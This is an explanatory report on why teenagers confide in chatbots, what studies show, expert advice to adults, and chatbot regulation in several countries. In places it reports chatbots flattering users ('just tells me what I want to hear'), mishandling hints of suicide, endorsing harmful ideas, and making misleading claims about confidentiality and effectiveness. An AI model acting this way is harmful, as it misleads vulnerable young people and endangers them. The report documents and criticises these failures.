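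Even if the states win, the verdicts may not settle whether chatbots make young people more distressed on average. A court could find that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's safety without deciding how many children it harmed. A wrongful-death case concerns one teenager, whose conversations may show what the chatbot wrote but not what would have happened without it. The suits could still help researchers, because lawyers can demand internal safety tests and complete conversations that companies rarely share. If those became public, researchers could learn what OpenAI knew, and when, about how ChatGPT responded to distressed teenagers.

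## Why young people turn to chatbots, and what adults are advised to do

Saved conversations show what teenagers write to chatbots, but researchers have to ask the teenagers why they chose a chatbot over someone they know, such as a sister.

*Young People's AI Use for Social and Emotional Purposes* (Figueroa, Lara Lombarde and colleagues, 2026), a youth-led study of general-purpose chatbots, drew on individual interviews and focus groups with 48 Americans aged 14 to 22. Participants used chatbots for emotional support, relationship advice, health questions and help with social skills. They liked the privacy, easy access, direct answers and advice that fitted their own situation. They often turned to a chatbot when a friend or adult wasn't available or professional help was hard to get. Young Canadians gave similar reasons to the national helpline Kids Help Phone in 2025, saying that replies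 came fast and felt personal and free of judgement.

Privacy here seems to mean privacy from people the young person knows. In *Why young people are turning to AI for support* (MacDonald, 2026), a New Zealand psychotherapist responds to the Ontario study by pointing out that a chatbot doesn't look shocked and won't tell your parents. In Horváth's account, Vaillancourt imagines being 15 with an embarrassing question and having to choose between an anonymous chatbot and a 45-year-old adult. But the company still receives every word, and since OpenAI introduced alerts for parents, it is no longer always true that a chatbot won't tell them.

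Cost and effort matter too. Hannah Kemp of the research company Surgo Health told MindSite News that opening ChatGPT is much easier than working out where to get help, whether insurance covers it and how to raise it with parents. Saanvi Arora, a 21-year-old mental health advocate, believes young people also like knowing that saying the wrong thing to a chatbot won't bring the police to their door.

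Surgo's researchers interviewed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 online and by phone in October and November 2025, then looked more closely at the 12% who used AI mainly for their mental health. Most people seeking support (69%) used general-purpose chatbots. One participant complained that the chatbot "just tells me what I want to hear." In 41% of cases, the chatbot did not suggest professional help. Kemp calls this a missed opportunity, though not every conversation about a bad day needs a referral.

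About half of the young people in Surgo's survey rated the support they got from chatbots as neutral to negative. Many of them may have had no strong view, though MindSite News describes them as displeased. In the Oxford survey, most users who didn't call the support helpful had no strong view.

The people Figueroa and colleagues interviewed worried about depending on AI and losing human relationships, partly because chatbots are so agreeable. Some of the replies they got were inaccurate or cold. The University of British Columbia trial with first-year students suggested that relief can be brief.

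Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026), in *Young people’s perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, asked what young people would want from a chatbot offered by a mental health service. They held nine online workshops in Australia with 32 people aged 18 to 30, who watched or tried a purpose-built chatbot called Mia. Some participants tried to make it fail by giving it vague problems or asking questions in other languages. Participants wanted the chatbot to be warm, to show what it based its answers on and to leave treatment to clinicians. They thought it should act as a guide, and that posing as a friend would be inappropriate in mental health care.

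Younger teenagers may disagree, since most of those in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred a chatbot that spoke like a caring friend. The 19 Australians who gave their details were 25 on average, and 14 of them had had mental health problems that affected their daily lives. They knew what treatment was like, so they were good judges of Mia, but they don't represent 13-year-olds who use ChatGPT. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with Uncapt, the company whose platform Mia runs on.

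### What interviews cannot count

Figueroa and colleagues found that most of their 48 interview participants kept their social and emotional AI use secret. That share may not hold for all young users, because interviewers choose people who have something to say and are willing to say it, and the most secretive users probably didn't volunteer. The sample is also small enough that if, for example, 30 of the 48 kept their use secret, the true share could be anywhere from about half to three quarters, even if the researchers had drawn the participants at random from all young users.

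Surgo's main survey was large enough to estimate prevalence, but the 12% who used AI mainly for their mental health were only about 130 to 160 people. If the 41% figure describes this group, its margin of error is about plus or minus eight percentage points.

The reasons people give for doing something are also not necessarily its causes. A boy may say that he writes to ChatGPT because it doesn't judge him, but boys who never confide in a chatbot may dislike being judged just as much. Researchers would have to ask both boys who confide in chatbots and boys who don't before concluding that fear of judgement leads to chatbot use.

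The interviews include examples that fit each explanation of the Ontario result. A participant who turned to AI because no friend was available fits reverse causation or a confounder such as isolation. One who fears becoming dependent on it describes a way chatbots could do harm. Forty-eight interviews can show that both happen, but not which is more common. If confiding in a chatbot is as taboo as Figueroa and colleagues believe, it is more likely that some students denied doing it in the surveys.

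### Ask why

The Ontario researchers' main advice, given by Vaillancourt in the University of Ottawa's statement, is to find out why a young person is using AI, not only whether they are. Her co-author Daphne Korczak, a child psychiatrist, adds in Horváth's article that doctors, teachers and parents should also ask how the young person uses it. The Jed Foundation tells parents to ask what their teenager likes about the chatbot and how it helps. Julie Robillard, a neuroscientist interviewed in *Youth are turning to AI for mental health support* (Tsui, 2026), wants families to discuss the risks of technology in everyday conversation.

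There is good evidence that adults need to ask young people whether they use chatbots for emotional support, since most who do tell nobody. It also makes sense to ask why they use them, because use alone is a weak sign of distress.

The advice to be nonjudgmental is based on professional opinion. No study described here compares a calm question with a blunt one or tests whether the conversation helps the teenager. Still, the advice is a sensible inference from the interviews, since someone who chose a chatbot because it doesn't judge will probably go back to it if her mother judges her. Young people do tell other people secrets when it feels safe. Kids Help Phone reports that three quarters of those who contact it share something they have never told anyone.

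Clinicians have particular reason to ask about AI use. In a June 2026 American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 American psychologists, 77% had spoken with patients who used AI for mental health support, diagnosis or conversation, and 39% had patients who used it to diagnose themselves (Liang, 2026, *Can AI be your therapist?*). These figures count psychologists with at least one such patient, so they don't show how many patients use AI in these ways.

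### Keep a person within reach

Vaillancourt describes a student's use of a chatbot as a chance to reconnect the student with human support. According to Medimap, she says adults need to make it clear, often, that they are available. In the same article, Jason Nagata, a pediatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, worries that chatbots imitate empathy but give teenagers no practice in negotiating, compromising or working through a conflict.

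The evidence for this advice is indirect but fairly encouraging. In the University of British Columbia trial, texting another student eased loneliness more than using the chatbot did. Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?* describes a 2020 study of more than 1,000 teenagers in which staying close to a friend was by far the most helpful strategy for those who were bullied. Neither study tested what happens when an adult offers to be available, and a teenager may not accept the offer.

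The advice is also hardest to follow for the young people who need it most. Vaillancourt acknowledges that some children have nobody to turn to, and that a chatbot is at least something for them. An adult who takes the chatbot away without giving such a child someone to talk to could leave the child worse off.

### Take a crisis to a person

The American Psychological Association, the Jed Foundation and Kids Help Phone advise young people to contact a person if they are in danger or thinking about suicide. Consuelo Cagande, a child psychiatrist quoted by 林, says chatbots lack the follow-up and crisis procedures of a health service.

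This recommendation has the best evidence. In SAFE-Teen, chatbots often responded badly to hints of suicide, with or without the safety instruction. Education Week (2025) reported that chatbots in the 2025 tests by Common Sense Media and Stanford typically missed conditions including psychosis, eating disorders and anxiety. OpenAI replied that it works with mental health experts to teach its models to recognise distress.

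These tests show how chatbots fail but don't measure how well people respond, and a tired parent can also miss a hint. But a parent can lock away the medicine, sit with a child all night and drive to a hospital, and a chatbot can do none of these. This power to act also discourages some young people from confiding in adults. If Arora is right about the police, adults should explain in advance what they would and would not do if a young person told them something frightening.

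More specific advice varies in how well research supports it:

| Advice | Who gives it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Set a goal and a rough time limit before opening a chatbot | Nagata | Indirect. Adults who talked to ChatGPT longer ended up lonelier, but they chose how long to talk |
| Check what the chatbot tells you | Nagata, Kids Help Phone | Chatbots do make mistakes. Whether an upset teenager will catch them is untested |
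| Notice whether sleep is changing | Nagata | Judgement alone. Device records show late-night use, but not its effect on sleep |
| Show a clinician what the chatbot said | Cagande | Judgement alone |
| Watch for a teenager who treats AI as a real person or starts to mistrust people she trusted | The Jed Foundation | Resembles some reports of delusions, mostly from adults. Untested as a warning sign |
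| Remember that AI can't replace professional care | The Jed Foundation, Cagande | In one experiment, a warning like this raised students' intention to seek help. Whether they sought it is unknown |

### Discourage it, guide it or build something safer

Some experts want young people to avoid certain chatbots altogether. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, says in *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (Sanford, 2025) that children and teenagers should not use chatbots designed to act like friends. The Jed Foundation also considers AI companions too risky for minors, although it accepts that teenagers may use AI to brainstorm or practise skills. Peter Selby of the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto asks, in Medimap's article, which parents would knowingly send their child to an unqualified therapist.

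A teenager on a waiting list may have nobody else to talk to, though Selby's question assumes that qualified help is available. Hao Yu, a health policy researcher interviewed in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), notes that only half of Americans with mental health needs receive treatment. He sees advantages in a chatbot being patient and needing no appointment, especially in rural areas. But those advantages don't make a chatbot better than nothing, and a month of emotional conversations seemed to do little for the adults in the British trial.

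The case against companion chatbots is stronger than the case against asking ChatGPT about a quarrel, because companies design companions to encourage attachment. But nobody knows how often companions harm teenagers, and forbidding them might not reduce how much teenagers rely on chatbots for emotional support. A teenager who loses access to a companion app can confide in another chatbot, and far more of the children in the Aura study had used ChatGPT than any companion app.

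Nagata thinks it may be unreasonable to expect teenagers not to use AI at all, and would rather help them get the benefits while limiting the harm. Kids Help Phone takes a similar approach. It suggests questions for young people to ask themselves, such as what they want from AI, whether what they share is private and how they will check the answers. These questions may help a young person who is calmly deciding how to use a chatbot, but the same person is less likely to look up a privacy policy when very upset.

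This guidance is harder for younger users to follow. SickKids' *The Rise of AI Companions*, a policy brief from Toronto's children's hospital, cites research in which children were less likely to challenge an AI system's answers or notice its mistakes than a person's. Robillard found that many chatbots make misleading claims about their effectiveness, accessibility and confidentiality, so even careful users may be misled. Guidance therefore works best for older teenagers using products that don't make such claims, and it shifts responsibility from the companies to the users.

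SickKids would put that responsibility on the companies. It wants the law to give them a duty of care towards children, with risk assessments, strong privacy settings by default and safeguards for crises. It also wants an independent regulator to oversee them. The Jed Foundation argues that regulation should depend on what a product does, so a chatbot that gives mental health advice would have to meet the same standards whether or not its maker calls it a mental health app.

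A single instruction prevented many failures in SAFE-Teen, which suggests that safer design is possible. There is also some evidence that purpose-built products can help. Horváth describes a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, in which users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list, but all 210 participants were adults. SickKids cites a study in which four in ten therapy chatbots endorsed at least half of the harmful ideas put to them, so products need testing even when their makers describe them as therapeutic.

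The Australian participants proposed keeping a young person's conversations private while giving clinicians a summary of their needs and any signs of danger. This might reassure a teenager who would never let an adult read her messages, provided someone told her about the summary before she started. The participants also feared that health services would use chatbots that seemed convincing to justify offering less human care. Poulsen and colleagues add that poorer patients might then be left with software while richer ones still saw people.

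A parent could combine these approaches by forbidding companion apps, setting some rules for ChatGPT and supporting stricter regulation. Much of the disagreement is about what a distressed teenager would do without a chatbot. The best way to find out would be a trial that asked some teenagers to stop confiding in one.

### Rules on chatbots and minors

Canada has no comprehensive law on chatbots. According to SickKids, Parliament did not pass the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and the current government has not reintroduced it. That leaves a voluntary code for companies and international standards that nobody can enforce. The Logic reported in 2026 that the government was considering how to pass a bill on online harms without tackling AI.

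American states have been much more active. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced nationwide that year, 16 of which became law. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break.

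Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services and services where users share content to protect children from harmful material, including material that encourages suicide or self-harm. The regulator, Ofcom, has said the Act covers some chatbots. As originally passed, it did not clearly cover private conversations with a chatbot that doesn't search the web.

Australia has gone further than Canada. SickKids reports that Australia's enforceable industry codes require chatbot companies to keep illegal and age-inappropriate content from children, with penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Even strict codes of this kind would do little to stop chatbots from giving polite, sympathetic but wrong answers to questions about friends.

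### A 13-year-old who asks a chatbot about her friends

Suppose a 13-year-old girl mentions to her school counsellor that she asks ChatGPT what to do when she quarrels with her friends. The Ontario researchers would have counted her among the 21%, but so far the counsellor knows only that she quarrels with her friends and wants advice.

A good first question doesn't make her defend herself. Emily Weinstein and Beck Tench of the Center for Digital Thriving suggest asking what kinds of questions feel easier to ask AI than a human, according to Spark & Stitch Institute's *AI Companions Are Talking to Kids*. The counsellor could then ask what happened in the most recent quarrel, what she typed, what ChatGPT replied, what she did next, and whether she told anyone else about it.

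Perhaps the girl says that her friend Leila had stopped saving her a seat at lunch, and ChatGPT suggested asking Leila whether something was wrong. She showed the reply to her cousin, then asked Leila and learned that Leila had felt ignored. Nothing in this account calls for an assessment. The counsellor could ask her what ChatGPT couldn't have known about Leila, which would probably teach her more about its limits than a warning would. The counsellor could also invite her to drop in next time.

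She might instead say that ChatGPT told her she deserved better friends, that she has eaten lunch alone since then, and that she writes to it until one in the morning because nobody else understands her. The counsellor should then focus more on her than on the chatbot, and ask how long she has felt like this, whether she still enjoys the things she used to, whether she is often too worried to sleep or concentrate, and whether anyone is bullying her. If she has felt this way for weeks, or if it is disrupting her sleep, schoolwork or friendships, she should see a doctor or mental health professional, whether or not she had used a chatbot.

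If she mentions wanting to die, hurting herself or someone hurting her, she needs help the same day. The counsellor should ask directly about her safety, stay with her and involve a crisis service and her parents, unless a parent is the danger. In Canada, anyone can call or text 9-8-8, the suicide crisis line, and young people can reach Kids Help Phone at 1-800-668-6868. The counsellor shouldn't assume that ChatGPT has already alerted anyone.

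The girl's first remark isn't enough for a diagnosis in any of these cases. Many of the Ontario students who had asked a chatbot for such advice scored below the clinical threshold. Clinicians diagnose anxiety or depression from symptoms, how long they have lasted and how much they interfere with daily life. Asking for advice about a quarrel is not a symptom, and quarrels are common at 13.

A parent could ask the same questions, though the girl may hold back if some of her conversations were about that parent. Taking her phone away immediately might stop the late-night messages, but it would teach her not to mention them again. If the phone is keeping her awake, she and the parent could agree where to leave it overnight and whom she can wake if she needs to talk. Whichever adult she told should ask again in a few weeks, since she and Leila may have fallen out again by then.
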